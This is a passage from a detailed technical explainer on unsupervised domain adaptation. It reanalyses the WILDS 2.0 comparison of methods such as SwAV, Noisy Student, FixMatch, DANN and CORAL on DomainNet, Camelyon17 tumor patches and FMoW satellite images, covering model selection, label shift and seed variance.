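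In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim reviewed 49 conference papers and noted that researchers seldom rerun the baselines they compare against. One of the most common tests was Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four visual styles. In papers from 2021, the best method beat a network trained only on source data by an average of 32.5 points on the shift where the gap was widest. When Musgrave and colleagues trained all the methods themselves, the widest gap was 12.7 points.

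Sagawa and colleagues also wanted to know how much a model could gain if its pseudo-labels were all correct. For iWildCam, FMoW, CivilComments and Amazon, they had made the "unlabeled" data by hiding its labels, so they could restore them. *Fully-labeled ERM* is ordinary supervised training on both the labeled data and this relabeled data. The test examples stay out of training, as in every other run. The researchers had no such labels for the other four datasets.

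The score for fully-labeled ERM helps explain why a method fails to improve on ordinary ERM. If fully-labeled ERM scores far higher than ordinary ERM, the additional examples could help a great deal, and the methods are failing to use them well. If the two scores are close, even perfect pseudo-labels would help little.

This ceiling is only informal, because another training method might make better use of the same labels, and pretraining might teach a model something that labels don't. Its meaning also depends on where the restored labels come from. In FMoW they come from the target domains, so the model no longer faces a new kind of data, but in iWildCam they come from other cameras, so the target cameras are still new to it. The researchers also left out 108,452 of the 819,120 additional iWildCam photographs because those photographs show species absent from the labeled training and test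 sets. The methods without labels had to train on them too.

### Reading the scores

Each score is an average over three to ten replicates, depending on the dataset. The number in parentheses is the standard deviation, which measures how much the replicates differ. The *standard error*, which measures the uncertainty of the average, is smaller. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of replicates, so a standard deviation of 6 points gives a standard error of 3.5 points with three replicates and 1.9 with ten.

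If two methods' average scores have standard errors a and b, the difference between them has a standard error of √(a² + b²). When both are 2 points, that comes to about 2.8, so a lead of 3 points could easily be chance. In their main results, Sagawa and colleagues bold the best score and any others that are within range of it given the standard errors. A bold score therefore doesn't mean that a method beat ERM, whose own score is bold on several datasets.

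The standard error leaves out two sources of variation. All replicates use the best settings from the search, so it does not cover the chance that ten other draws would have found better or worse ones. It also does not cover variation between target domains. Camelyon17 has a single target hospital, so repeating the training with more seeds does not show how a method would do at another one.

### The check on DomainNet

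The seven methods had done well elsewhere, and the WILDS versions differ slightly from the originals, so poor results on WILDS could have come from faulty code. To find out, Sagawa and colleagues ran the six image methods on DomainNet, a standard test with about 600,000 pictures of objects in six styles. They trained on 120,906 labeled photographs and 48,212 unlabeled sketches, then tested on other photographs and sketches. They ran only this pair of styles because the aim was to check the code.

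The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three replicates.

| Method | Sketches (OOD) | Sketches, compared with ERM | Photographs (ID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 50.2 (0.4) | +14.3 | 80.8 (0.2) |
| Noisy Student | 39.7 (0.2) | +3.8 | 82.0 (0.3) |
| DANN | 39.4 (0.8) | +3.5 | 77.8 (0.2) |
| SwAV | 38.2 (0.4) | +2.3 | 79.0 (0.3) |
| Pseudo-Label | 36.1 (0.4) | +0.2 | 79.9 (0.2) |
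| ERM | 35.9 (0.3) | – | 82.5 (0.3) |
| ERM without augmentation | 34.9 (0.2) | −1.0 | 82.6 (0.0) |
| CORAL | 33.6 (0.6) | −2.3 | 79.1 (0.4) |

Sagawa and colleagues conclude that every method except CORAL improved on ERM on sketches. For Pseudo-Label this is doubtful, because its lead of 0.2 points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 0.3. That lead also depended on strong augmentation of the labeled photographs; with weak augmentation, Pseudo-Label scored 32.0%, well below ERM. All six methods did somewhat worse than ERM on new photographs, the same kind of image as the labeled data.

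The check is convincing for FixMatch, because broken code would probably not produce a 14-point gain. It is also fairly convincing for DANN, whose 39.4% is close to the 40.0% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same shift. Noisy Student scored 7 points above an earlier published result, but that result came from networks without ImageNet pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues had reported 40.6% for Pseudo-Label, 4.5 points higher than Sagawa and colleagues found. Sagawa and colleagues attributed the gap to differences in tuning. If they are right, tuning mattered far more here than the choice between Pseudo-Label and ERM.

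CORAL did worse than ERM, and the researchers found no published CORAL score for this shift to compare with. The low score does not necessarily mean the code had a bug. In tests by Musgrave and colleagues, CORAL beat a source-only network by 1.9 points on Office-31, another set of object photographs, and by 0.6 on Office-Home, although it gained 11.9 points on a shift between two sets of digits.

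DomainNet can test only the image classification code. The versions of these methods for wealth prediction, wheat detection, molecules and text had no similar test, and neither did masked language modeling.

### Tuning with and without target labels

FixMatch gained 14.3 points on DomainNet but scored below ERM on all four WILDS datasets where it ran. The tuning differed as well as the shift, so this contrast alone doesn't show that real-world shifts are harder to adapt to than the shift from photographs to sketches. On DomainNet, Sagawa and colleagues chose hyperparameters by accuracy on the training sketches, using the true labels. They acknowledge that this overestimates how well the methods would do in practice, and say they did it to match earlier work.

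Choosing models by their accuracy on target labels was common. Of the 49 papers that Musgrave and colleagues reviewed, 35 came with official code, and the code for 30 of those chose models this way. Three more used target labels in part. Six papers reported using one of three methods that need no target labels, but the code for five of them used the labels. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes the results of such unfair selection as a mini "replication crisis".

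Someone without target labels has to choose a model by an indirect measure. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring the loss on labeled source examples, with more weight on those that resemble the target data. *Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) suggested favoring models whose features for target examples form dense clusters, on the theory that each cluster is a class. A third option is to favor models that are confident about each target example but predict a variety of classes overall.

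Musgrave and colleagues tested all three measures on 11 shifts. Tuning with these measures instead of target labels lowered DANN's score by an average of 5.5 to 11.5 points and CORAL's by 7.8 to 13.8, even after the researchers discarded models that did poorly on source data. When tuned on target labels, DANN beat a source-only network by an average of 5.4 points on Office-31 and 3.1 on Office-Home, so losses of this size could easily erase its lead.

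When the clustering measure was used to choose among all methods and settings at once, the model it selected for each of the 11 shifts did no better than guessing. A network that maps every target image to nearly the same point produces one very dense cluster, so a useless model can get an excellent score.

Later, broader tests also found large differences between measures. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) compared eight of them on a million saved models. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) covered 51 shifts in images, text, tables and brain signals, mostly with simpler methods than neural networks. It reported the correlation between each measure and accuracy on the target, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.98 for tuning with target labels, 0.71 for the best of the six label-free measures,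 and 0.06 or below for three of the others.

The best one was *circular validation*. It adapts a model from source to target, labels the target data with that model, adapts back from target to source, and checks how many of the original source labels it recovers. Lalou and colleagues did not try it on neural networks because it means training everything twice. They found DANN hard to tune without target labels, and on brain signals DANN scored 41%, against 54% for a network with no adaptation.

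These losses can't be applied directly to WILDS, where the researchers had labeled validation data from domains outside the training set. Such data is less helpful than target labels but probably better than no labels from new domains. ERM was tuned on the same validation data, so the lack of target labels for tuning explains the other methods' poor results only if it hurt their accuracy more than ERM's. This is plausible, since they had more settings to tune. Lalou and colleagues found that some methods lost up to 10% accuracy without target labels, and suggest that those methods may have more settings or be more sensitive to them.

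There is also some evidence against the tuning explanation. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) trained ten adaptation methods, including DANN, on a 126-class version of DomainNet and saved 20 models from each. For the shift from photographs to sketches, the model with the best accuracy on labeled photographs was only 0.5 points worse on sketches than the best of the 200. On the other 11 shifts, the corresponding gap ranged from 0 to 4.7 points. The test did not include FixMatch or a search over hyperparameters, so it may understate the benefit of target labels. Even so, the benefit would have to be several times larger to account for FixMatch's 14-point gain.

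Kay and colleagues did the same for WILDS models and measured plain accuracy. Choosing by in-distribution validation lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on iWildCam, 4.3 on Camelyon17, 0.8 on FMoW and 0.1 on Amazon. These figures suggest that selection matters a lot for wildlife and tumor images and very little for reviews. They don't measure how much accuracy the seven methods lost, because none of these models used unlabeled data and the 2021 comparison used OOD validation data, which should be a better guide.

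Tuning could plausibly hide a gain of a few points on some WILDS datasets, but it is unlikely to explain the whole contrast with DomainNet. One could test this directly by tuning on DomainNet with a third style, such as paintings, as the validation domain, or by tuning on WILDS with target labels to see how far the scores rise. Sagawa and colleagues report neither test.

A small number of target labels may be enough to choose a model. In Kay and colleagues' method, a person labels the examples that best distinguish the candidate models. With fewer than 25 labels, the method found a model within one point of the best in over half of their 26 tests, though on CivilComments it did worse than labeling comments at random. Musgrave and colleagues argue that anyone who has target labels should also train on them, not just use them to select a model. With 25 labels, though, it may be better to use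 them to choose among models that are already trained.

Researchers still have no standard way to select models without target labels. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its own models without target labels but compares them with rival models that other researchers had selected by target accuracy. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses two label-free measures, one of which gives the best score to the model that agrees most with the other candidates. In the tests by Kay and colleagues, selecting models by that measure lowered performance by 0.9 points on iWildCam but 13.1 on Camelyon17. *PAS* (2026) reports a score that predicts, before any adaptation, which source data or pretrained model will work best. The score correlated well with target accuracy on four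 image classification benchmarks, each with a single source domain.

### Other possible handicaps

Many image networks use *batch normalization*, which rescales features by their average and spread within each batch. For CORAL, DANN and Pseudo-Label, Sagawa and colleagues put labeled and unlabeled examples in the same batch and normalized them together. With 15 unlabeled examples for every labeled one, the unlabeled examples largely determine how the network rescales the labeled ones. The researchers did the same with FixMatch's strongly altered images. They normalized the two kinds of data separately for Noisy Student and SwAV, which were also the only methods with clear gains on WILDS.

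This could be a coincidence, because those two methods also differ from the others in more basic ways. FixMatch did very well on DomainNet, apparently with the same joint normalization, so the practice doesn't always ruin a method's results. Running the methods on WILDS both with and without joint normalization would have settled the question, but the researchers did not do this.

CORAL and DANN may also have been at a disadvantage because they are older methods. Results from Musgrave and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. When they tuned every method on target labels, the best one beat DANN by 2.0 points on Office-31 and 4.1 on Office-Home, and beat CORAL by 5.5 and 6.6. The WILDS code includes one newer method, AFN, but the 2021 paper has no results for it.

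A larger improvement might come from using the domain annotations, which CORAL and DANN ignore when they pool the data. WILDS records which camera took each wildlife photograph, labeled or unlabeled. A method that used this information could learn which differences between photographs come from the location and which from the animal.

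## Tumor detection across hospitals (Camelyon17)

Breast cancer can spread to the lymph nodes, so pathologists examine thin slices of the nodes under a microscope for tumor cells. In Camelyon17, a model gets a 96-by-96-pixel patch of a digitized slice and predicts whether the central 32-by-32 square contains any tumor. Sagawa and colleagues trained the models on 302,436 labeled patches from three Dutch hospitals, tuned them on 34,904 from a fourth, and tested them on 85,054 from a fifth. The methods that use unlabeled data also got 600,030 unlabeled patches from the fifth hospital.

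Half of the test patches contain tumor, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over replicates.

| Method | Test hospital (OOD) | Compared with ERM | Training hospitals (ID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 91.4 (2.0) | +9.4 | 92.3 (0.4) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | +4.7 | 93.2 (0.5) |
| ERM | 82.0 (7.4) | – | 90.6 (1.2) |
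| CORAL | 77.9 (6.6) | −4.1 | 90.4 (0.9) |
| FixMatch | 71.0 (4.9) | −11.0 | 91.3 (1.1) |
| ERM without augmentation | 70.8 (7.2) | −11.2 | 85.8 (1.9) |
| DANN | 68.4 (9.2) | −13.6 | 86.9 (2.2) |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 (8.2) | −14.3 | 91.3 (1.3) |

SwAV did almost as well at the new hospital as at the training hospitals, while ERM lost 8.6 points. The other four methods averaged lower than ERM at the new hospital, even though they had 600,030 images from it. FixMatch and Pseudo-Label scored slightly higher than ERM at the training hospitals, so they had learned to recognize tumors there, but what they learned carried over badly to the new hospital.

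Even with SwAV's accuracy, a model would raise many false alarms in practice, because about 95% of the patches on a real slide are normal. If the model is right 91.4% of the time on both classes, nearly two in three of the patches it flags as tumor will be normal.

### Augmentation and staining

Laboratories stain tissue to make the cells visible. Their staining protocols differ, so slides from one hospital may look pinker or more purple than slides from another. A model trained on slides from three hospitals may learn to associate a certain shade with tumor, which will lead to errors at a hospital with a different protocol.

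Sagawa and colleagues note that the color changes in their strong augmentation imitate these differences. Seven of the 13 operations in the pool change color or tone. Training on tissue in many tints, with labels that don't depend on the tint, should make a model less likely to rely on tint.

Augmentation raised ERM's accuracy by 11.2 points at the test hospital and by 4.8 at the training hospitals. The larger gain at the test hospital fits the staining explanation. But the researchers turned all the alterations on or off together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing color from any effect of rotation and masking.

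The gain from augmentation required no data from the test hospital and was larger than the 9.4 points that SwAV added on top of it. FixMatch, DANN and Pseudo-Label used the same augmentation but still scored about the same as ERM without augmentation, or lower.

### How much the random seed matters

ERM's standard deviation across replicates that differed only in random seed was 1.2 points at the training hospitals and 7.4 at the test hospital. Training on the same labeled data can apparently produce many models that perform about equally well at three hospitals but very differently at a fourth or fifth.

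If ERM's scores follow a bell curve, about one run in ten would beat SwAV's average of 91.4%, and about one in six would fall below 75%. A researcher who reports a single run, or the best of several, could therefore find a ten-point gain for a method that is no better than ERM.

Averages are more reliable. WILDS datasets have between three and ten replicates each. SwAV leads ERM by 3.9 standard errors if there were ten replicates here and by 2.1 if there were three. Noisy Student's lead is less certain, at 2.0 standard errors with ten replicates and 1.1 with three. CORAL trails ERM by 1.3 standard errors with ten and 0.7 with three, so it may be no worse than ERM on this dataset. DANN, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch each trail ERM by at least 2.0 standard errors even with three replicates.

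The choice of test slides also adds randomness to the results, because the test patches come from just ten slides and patches from the same slide tend to look alike. A different set of slides could change all the scores, and perhaps the ranking.

SwAV and Noisy Student also vary less between runs, which matters because a hospital will probably install one model, not an average of several. Accuracy two standard deviations below the average is 87.4% for SwAV and 67.2% for ERM, so an unlucky SwAV run is still useful, unlike an unlucky ERM run.

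The spread of Noisy Student's scores is harder to interpret because its first teachers were models from the ERM experiments. If all the students had the same teacher, that would make their scores more similar, and an unusually good teacher would have raised them all.

### When the two sets contain different shares of tumor

The labeled and unlabeled patches differ in how often they contain tumor, as well as in the hospital they come from. The WILDS team selected the labeled patches so that half contain tumor, but drew the unlabeled ones at random from each slide. Sagawa and colleagues therefore expect only about 5% of the unlabeled patches to contain tumor. This difference in class frequency, known as *label shift*, could explain why CORAL and DANN did badly, since both methods try to make the features of the two sets match.

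Suppose the penalty works perfectly, so that the labeled and unlabeled features have the same distribution. Suppose also that the classifier makes no mistakes on the labeled patches, half of which contain tumor. It then labels half of the unlabeled patches as tumor too.

Out of 100 unlabeled patches, the classifier labels 50 as tumor, but only 5 contain tumor. It must therefore mislabel at least 45 of the 95 normal patches. At best, it labels all 5 tumor patches and 50 of the 95 normal ones (53%) correctly. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is then about 76%. If it missed one tumor patch, it would have to mislabel another normal patch in its place, and balanced accuracy would fall to about 66%.

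More generally, if a share s of the labeled patches and a smaller share t of the unlabeled patches contain tumor, balanced accuracy on the unlabeled patches is at most

1 − (s − t) / (2(1 − t)).

With s = 0.5, the limit is 76% for t = 0.05, 83% for t = 0.25 and 100% for t = 0.5. The limit also applies to the WILDS test score if the tumor and normal patches in the test set each resemble their unlabeled counterparts.

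This example is an illustration, not Sagawa and colleagues' diagnosis. Real training matches features only partly, and no classifier in the study was perfect on the labeled data. DANN's 68.4% is below the limit, consistent with the example. CORAL's 77.9% is slightly above it, which is possible because CORAL matches only the features' means and covariances, and its penalty may not have matched even those completely.

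Tuning might not have revealed the problem, because the penalty matched the labeled features to those of the fifth hospital, but the researchers chose its weight by accuracy at the fourth. A weight that distorted the features of normal tissue from the fifth hospital could still have given high accuracy on the fourth hospital's validation data.

### The theory behind the example

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that matching features across domains and achieving low source error do not guarantee low target error. In their counterexample, inputs are single numbers, spread evenly between −1 and 0 in the source domain and between 1 and 2 in the target domain. The correct answer is 1 for inputs between −½ and 1½ and 0 otherwise, so one simple rule is perfect on both domains.

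Suppose the featurizer adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly. But the correct label is 1 in the upper half of that range for the source and in the lower half for the target. At every point, a classifier that is right about one domain is wrong about the other, so its two error rates always add up to 100%.

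This featurizer reduces the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound to zero but raises the joint error term from 0 to 1. The classes are equally common in both domains, so the failure does not require label shift.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that under label shift, when class shares differ between source and target, any method that makes the features match has a minimum combined error on the two domains. For the tumor data, this minimum is simple to calculate if the features match exactly. The classifier must then label the same share r of patches as tumor in both sets, so it is wrong on at least |0.5 − r| of the labeled patches and |r − 0.05| of the unlabeled ones. These add up to at least 0.45 for any r. Lowering r from 0.5 toward 0.05 reduces the minimum error on the unlabeled patches but raises it equally on the labeled ones.

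*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which learn invariant features while minimizing source error are "fundamentally flawed" when class shares differ. That seems too strong when the difference is small (unlike a drop from 50% to 5%), because the unavoidable error may then be smaller than the gain from adapting to a new hospital's colors.

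### Evidence from simulated label shift

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on 14 datasets, including Camelyon17. They used the target labels to resample each target dataset into versions whose class proportions differed mildly or severely from the source's. This gave 560 pairs of source and target data, on which they trained more than 30,000 models.

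Popular methods often beat a model trained only on source data when class proportions stayed the same, but often did worse than that model under severe label shift. Earlier work had shown this failure for adversarial methods such as DANN, and Garg and colleagues found that it was common among the other popular methods too, including self-training. Their simulations did not use the WILDS 2.0 unlabeled patches, so they show that label shift can cause this failure, but not that it did in the 2021 comparison.

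They also tested a two-step correction. Before each pass through the data, it samples the labeled examples equally from each class and does the same for the unlabeled examples, using the model's pseudo-labels. After training, it adjusts the classifier's probabilities using an estimate of the target's class shares. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large label shifts, and it changed accuracy by less than half a point when there was no shift. Two methods designed for label shift, IW-CDANN and SENTRY, often failed to beat the source-only model.

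The correction might help less on Camelyon17 because tumor is rare in the unlabeled patches. Suppose a model is right on 80% of each class. Out of 100 unlabeled patches, it would label as tumor 4 of the 5 that contain tumor and 19 of the 95 that don't. Sampling equally from its "tumor" and "normal" groups would raise the true share of tumor only from 5% to about 9%. If the model were right on 95% of each class, the share would reach 25%, still half that of the labeled data.

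The second step would probably lower the WILDS score, because half of the test patches contain tumor. The step would make the classifier predict tumor less often, to suit a hospital where only 5% of patches contain it.

### Other possible causes

Label shift can't be the only reason CORAL does badly, because CORAL also scored below ERM on DomainNet, one of the starting datasets that Garg and colleagues describe as having little or no label shift.

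Another possible cause is noise. Napoli (2026), in *Variance-reduced Domain Adaptation using Paired Sampling*, argues that small batches give such poor estimates of the difference between two sets of features that the penalty can destabilize training. Each Camelyon17 batch held 168 patches, of which only ten or eleven were labeled at a ratio of 15 unlabeled patches to one labeled patch. The network produces 1,024 features per patch, so CORAL would have to estimate more than half a million variances and covariances from those ten or eleven patches.

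Napoli's remedy is to choose the examples in each batch so that their errors tend to cancel. On Spawrious, a test in which dogs appear against unfamiliar backgrounds, this raised CORAL's average accuracy from 62.5% to 70.2%, compared with 58.6% for ERM. Napoli did not test the method on tumor images, and ordinary CORAL already beat ERM on Spawrious, so it is unclear how much of the Camelyon17 result is due to noise.

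All four methods that scored below ERM normalized labeled and unlabeled patches together, which may have added to the problem. With 15 unlabeled patches for every labeled one, only about 8% of the patches in a batch would contain tumor, so the network would rescale the labeled patches mainly by the statistics of normal tissue from the fifth hospital.

Training CORAL and DANN on unlabeled patches, half of them tumor, could separate the effect of label shift from the other causes. The unlabeled slides have no annotations to identify tumor patches, but researchers could hide the labels on some of the ten annotated slides from the fifth hospital and test on the rest.

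### Why one form of self-training worked

Label shift affects self-training differently, because pseudo-labels don't force the two sets to have equal shares of tumor. However, most of the "tumor" pseudo-labels can be wrong. If 5 of 100 patches contain tumor and the model is right on 80% of each class, it labels 23 patches "tumor", of which 19 are normal. Of the 77 patches it labels "normal", 76 are normal.

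Pseudo-Label and FixMatch train only on confident predictions, which removes some of these errors but not the ones the model is confident about. Noisy Student keeps every label, yet it was the only one of the three to score above ERM, so the rarity of tumors can't by itself explain why the other two failed. Sagawa and colleagues point to Noisy Student's fully trained teacher, an explanation that also comes up for the satellite data.

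The many correct "normal" labels may also have helped Noisy Student. The student learns from them what healthy tissue looks like at the fifth hospital, including its colors, which could reduce false alarms there.

### What SwAV's gain shows

SwAV compares unlabeled patches only with one another, so it does not push their share of tumor to match that of the labeled data. With about 20 equally filled clusters, tumor patches making up 5% of the total could also fill a cluster of their own.

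The size of SwAV's gain is harder to interpret than it looks, because the Camelyon17 network did not start from ImageNet weights. The networks for five of the other seven datasets were already pretrained on ImageNet or on general text. On Camelyon17, ERM had to learn to see from the labeled patches alone, while SwAV first trained for up to 400 passes over 600,030 tissue images. Its 9.4 points combine at least three possible benefits:

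- starting from any pretrained network at all
- pretraining on tissue, from whichever hospital
- pretraining on tissue from the hospital where the model will be tested

Only the last is a benefit specific to unlabeled target data. SwAV's own augmentation further complicates the comparison with ERM. During pretraining, it changes the colors of the patches, turns some of them gray and blurs them, which may teach the network to ignore staining more thoroughly than ERM's augmentation does.

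No run in the 2021 comparison separates these benefits. One could pretrain the same network on ImageNet, on tissue from the three training hospitals, and on tissue from the fifth hospital, then fine-tune all three versions the same way. WILDS 2.0 already includes 1,799,247 unlabeled patches from the training hospitals for the second version. Sagawa and colleagues also mention The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with tens of thousands of slides from many hospitals and types of cancer. If pretraining on such an archive worked as well as pretraining on a new hospital's own images, the hospital would not need to collect those images before using a model.

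On DomainNet, where every network started from ImageNet weights, SwAV gained only 2.3 points over ERM. This suggests that part of its gain on Camelyon17 came from pre-training a network that would otherwise have started with random weights. But like the Camelyon17 network, the PovertyMap network didn't start from ImageNet weights, and SwAV did worse than ERM there, so pre-training such a network doesn't always help.

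### A general-purpose vision model in 2026

Weill and Wang (2026) give some indirect evidence about general pretraining in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*. They took DINOv2, a large vision model that Meta had pretrained without labels on 142 million general images, and fine-tuned it on the labeled patches from the three training hospitals. They used pseudo-labels only to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

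Their method first fine-tunes a separate copy of DINOv2 on 33,560 held-out patches from the training hospitals. This second model assigns each patch in a sample from the fifth hospital a probability q of containing tumor. After every epoch (a pass through the training data), the method compares q with the main model's probability p, using the loss

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and finally keeps the version with the lowest average loss. Weill and Wang compared this rule with two others: choosing the version with the lowest loss on held-out patches from the training hospitals, and choosing by the true labels of the sample, which a real user would not have.

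The table gives the epoch each rule chose, the loss on other patches from the fifth hospital, and the accuracy for the two runs where it was reported.

| Run | Chosen on training hospitals | Chosen with pseudo-labels | Chosen with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epoch 8: loss 1.94, accuracy 53.1% | Epoch 1: loss 0.66, accuracy 73.2% | Epoch 1: loss 0.66, accuracy 73.2% |
| 2 | Epoch 18: loss 2.28 | Epoch 2: loss 1.08 | Epoch 5: loss 0.32 |
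| 3 | Epoch 21: loss 2.05, accuracy 69.5% | Epoch 13: loss 0.71, accuracy 75.7% | Epoch 2: loss 0.31, accuracy 86.1% |

Held-out data from the training hospitals was a poor basis for choosing a version of the model. In the first run, the loss on that data fell from 0.111 to 0.040 over eight epochs, while the loss at the fifth hospital roughly tripled. Using pseudo-labels led to a better choice in every run, though the version chosen in the third run was 10 points less accurate than the best available.

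The probabilities were still poor. A model that gave every patch a 50% chance of tumor would have a loss of 0.69, while the versions chosen with pseudo-labels averaged 0.82. They were right more than half the time, but they gave their wrong answers too high a probability.

General pretraining alone fell well short of SwAV's result. Even with true labels used to choose when to stop training, the reported accuracies were 73.2% and 86.1%, compared with SwAV's average of 91.4%. This makes it less likely that SwAV gained simply by starting from a pretrained network, and more likely that pretraining on tissue images mattered. These results don't show whether the tissue had to come from the fifth hospital. The comparison is also loose, since the two studies used different networks, augmentation and training settings, and fine-tuning may have erased some of what DINOv2 had learned.

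The three runs again differed widely, partly because of their seeds and partly because the first used a lower learning rate. Weill and Wang tested how much the choice of test patches mattered by dividing the fifth hospital's patches into selection and test halves in ten different ways, keeping the third run's models fixed. The results barely changed, but both halves contain patches from the same ten slides, so this is weak evidence of how the models would do on new slides.

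The sample in this experiment also came from the balanced test set rather than the 600,030 unlabeled patches, so the pseudo-labels were never tested with the 5% share of tumor that a hospital's own unlabeled slides would contain. Weill and Wang proved guarantees for their method in simpler models, assuming that the same input has the same chance of each label in both domains. They say this theory does not cover the tumor experiment, partly because differences in scanners and staining probably break the assumption.

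## Land use from satellite images (FMoW)

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) tests whether a model can classify the building or land in a satellite image into one of 62 use categories. Sagawa and colleagues trained models on 76,863 labeled images from before 2013, tuned them on 19,915 from 2013 to 2016, and tested them on 22,108 from 2016 on. For methods that use unlabeled data, they added 173,208 unlabeled images from the test years.

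Some of these unlabeled images show places that are new to the model, and others show places from the labeled training set, photographed again in the test years. The model has already trained on the labels of these repeated places, so its pseudo-labels for them are more likely to be right, but it probably learns less from these images about unfamiliar places. The test locations appear in neither the labeled nor the unlabeled training data.

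A model's score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst, out of Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. This can be far below its average accuracy. For example, *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists an ERM network that is right on 53.0% of the test images overall but only 32.3% in the worst region.

The worst region is usually Africa, probably because few of the labeled images come from there, so a model learns what a school or a hospital looks like mostly from other continents, where building materials, street layouts and vegetation differ. The mix of land uses may differ too. A model that also trains on true labels from the test years does much better in its worst region, so the images themselves are not too hard to classify.

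The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over replicates.

| Method | Worst region, test years (OOD) | Compared with ERM | Training years (ID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully-labeled ERM | 58.7 (1.4) | +23.9 | 65.4 (0.4) |
| Noisy Student | 37.8 (0.6) | +3.0 | 61.3 (0.4) |
| SwAV | 36.3 (1.0) | +1.5 | 61.8 (1.0) |
| ERM | 34.8 (1.5) | – | 60.6 (0.6) |
| DANN | 34.6 (1.7) | −0.2 | 57.9 (0.8) |
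| CORAL | 34.1 (0.6) | −0.7 | 58.9 (0.3) |
| Pseudo-Label | 33.7 (0.2) | −1.1 | 60.9 (0.5) |
| ERM without augmentation | 33.7 (1.5) | −1.1 | 59.3 (0.7) |
| FixMatch | 32.1 (2.0) | −2.7 | 58.6 (2.4) |

Noisy Student leads ERM by 3.2 standard errors, even assuming only three replicates. SwAV's lead is less certain, at 1.4 standard errors assuming three replicates and 2.6 assuming ten. CORAL and DANN scored about the same as ERM, a much better result than DANN had on the tumor data.

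SwAV's gain is easier to interpret here than on Camelyon17. Every method on FMoW started from ImageNet weights, so SwAV's 1.5-point gain can't come from starting with a pretrained network instead of a random one. It could still come from pretraining on satellite images in general, regardless of their dates.

### How much of the possible gain the methods recovered

True labels for the 173,208 images raised ERM's score by 23.9 points, from 34.8% to 58.7%. Noisy Student, which had the same images without the labels, gained 3.0 points, or about 13% of that increase. SwAV's gain was about 6% of the increase from labels.

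With three replicates, the standard error of Noisy Student's gain is about 0.9 points, so the recovered share is roughly 9% to 16%. Even at the top of that range, more than 80% remains unrecovered. The images contain a lot of information that would help in the worst region, but none of the six methods run on FMoW extracted much of it without labels.

The extra labels added only 4.8 points in the training years but helped far more in the test years, so the gap between the two scores fell from 25.8 points to 6.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from having labels for the new conditions, and probably less came from having more labeled data overall.

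Pseudo-labels are least reliable in the worst region, where the score is measured. If ERM's accuracy on the unlabeled images from that region is 34.8%, as it is on the test images, then nearly two-thirds of its pseudo-labels there are wrong. Noisy Student trains on all of them in its first round, so it is perhaps surprising that it gained anything.

### Fixed and constantly updated pseudo-labels

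FixMatch scored 5.7 points below Noisy Student, although both train on pseudo-labels and use weakly and strongly altered copies of each image. A major difference is that Noisy Student uses fixed labels from an already trained teacher model for a whole round of training, while FixMatch generates new labels in every batch from the start of training.

FixMatch can reinforce a model's errors. Suppose an unlabeled image shows an African school with a metal roof, and early in training the model assigns "factory" a probability of 0.92. If the threshold is 0.9, the model trains on a strongly altered copy of the image with the label "factory", which strengthens the link between metal roofs and factories. The probability of "factory" for another school with a metal roof may then rise from 0.85 to 0.91, so that image passes the threshold too. Labeled images of schools with metal roofs could correct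 the error, but the training set may contain few of them.

Noisy Student's teacher can make the same mistake about the first school. But if it labeled the second one "school", that label stays fixed for the whole round, so training on it can correct the student if the student starts to predict something else. The disadvantage is that the wrong label for the first school also stays fixed until the next round.

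Sagawa and colleagues inferred from the contrast that updating pseudo-labels dynamically might hurt generalization. They cited Xie and colleagues, who had argued for using a fully trained teacher, based on preliminary experiments on ImageNet. That argument doesn't fully apply to FixMatch, because it was mainly about models being uncertain early in training. Xie and colleagues named filtering out low-confidence examples as a common workaround, and FixMatch already does this. The school example depends on a different problem, wrong predictions made with high confidence.

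FixMatch's loss also limits the influence of early labels. *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (2022) points out that the method divides its unlabeled loss by the number of all unlabeled images, including those that fail the threshold. An FMoW batch of 72 images with a 7:1 ratio of unlabeled to labeled images has 63 unlabeled images. If six of them pass, the unlabeled loss is only about a tenth of what it would be if all 63 passed with similar losses. This makes lasting damage from the first few batches less likely, but it doesn't protect against confident errors that spread later.

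The 2021 comparison doesn't show the effect of updating labels alone, because the two methods also differ in dropout, confidence thresholds, batch normalization and the number of networks trained. Constant updating also did no obvious harm on DomainNet, where FixMatch beat Noisy Student by more than 10 points.

Pseudo-Label's result adds some support to the inference, since that method also makes new labels in every batch and also scored below ERM. A direct test would be to run Noisy Student with new labels in every batch and change nothing else, or to start FixMatch from a fully trained ERM model, but Sagawa and colleagues report neither experiment.

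### What later experiments found

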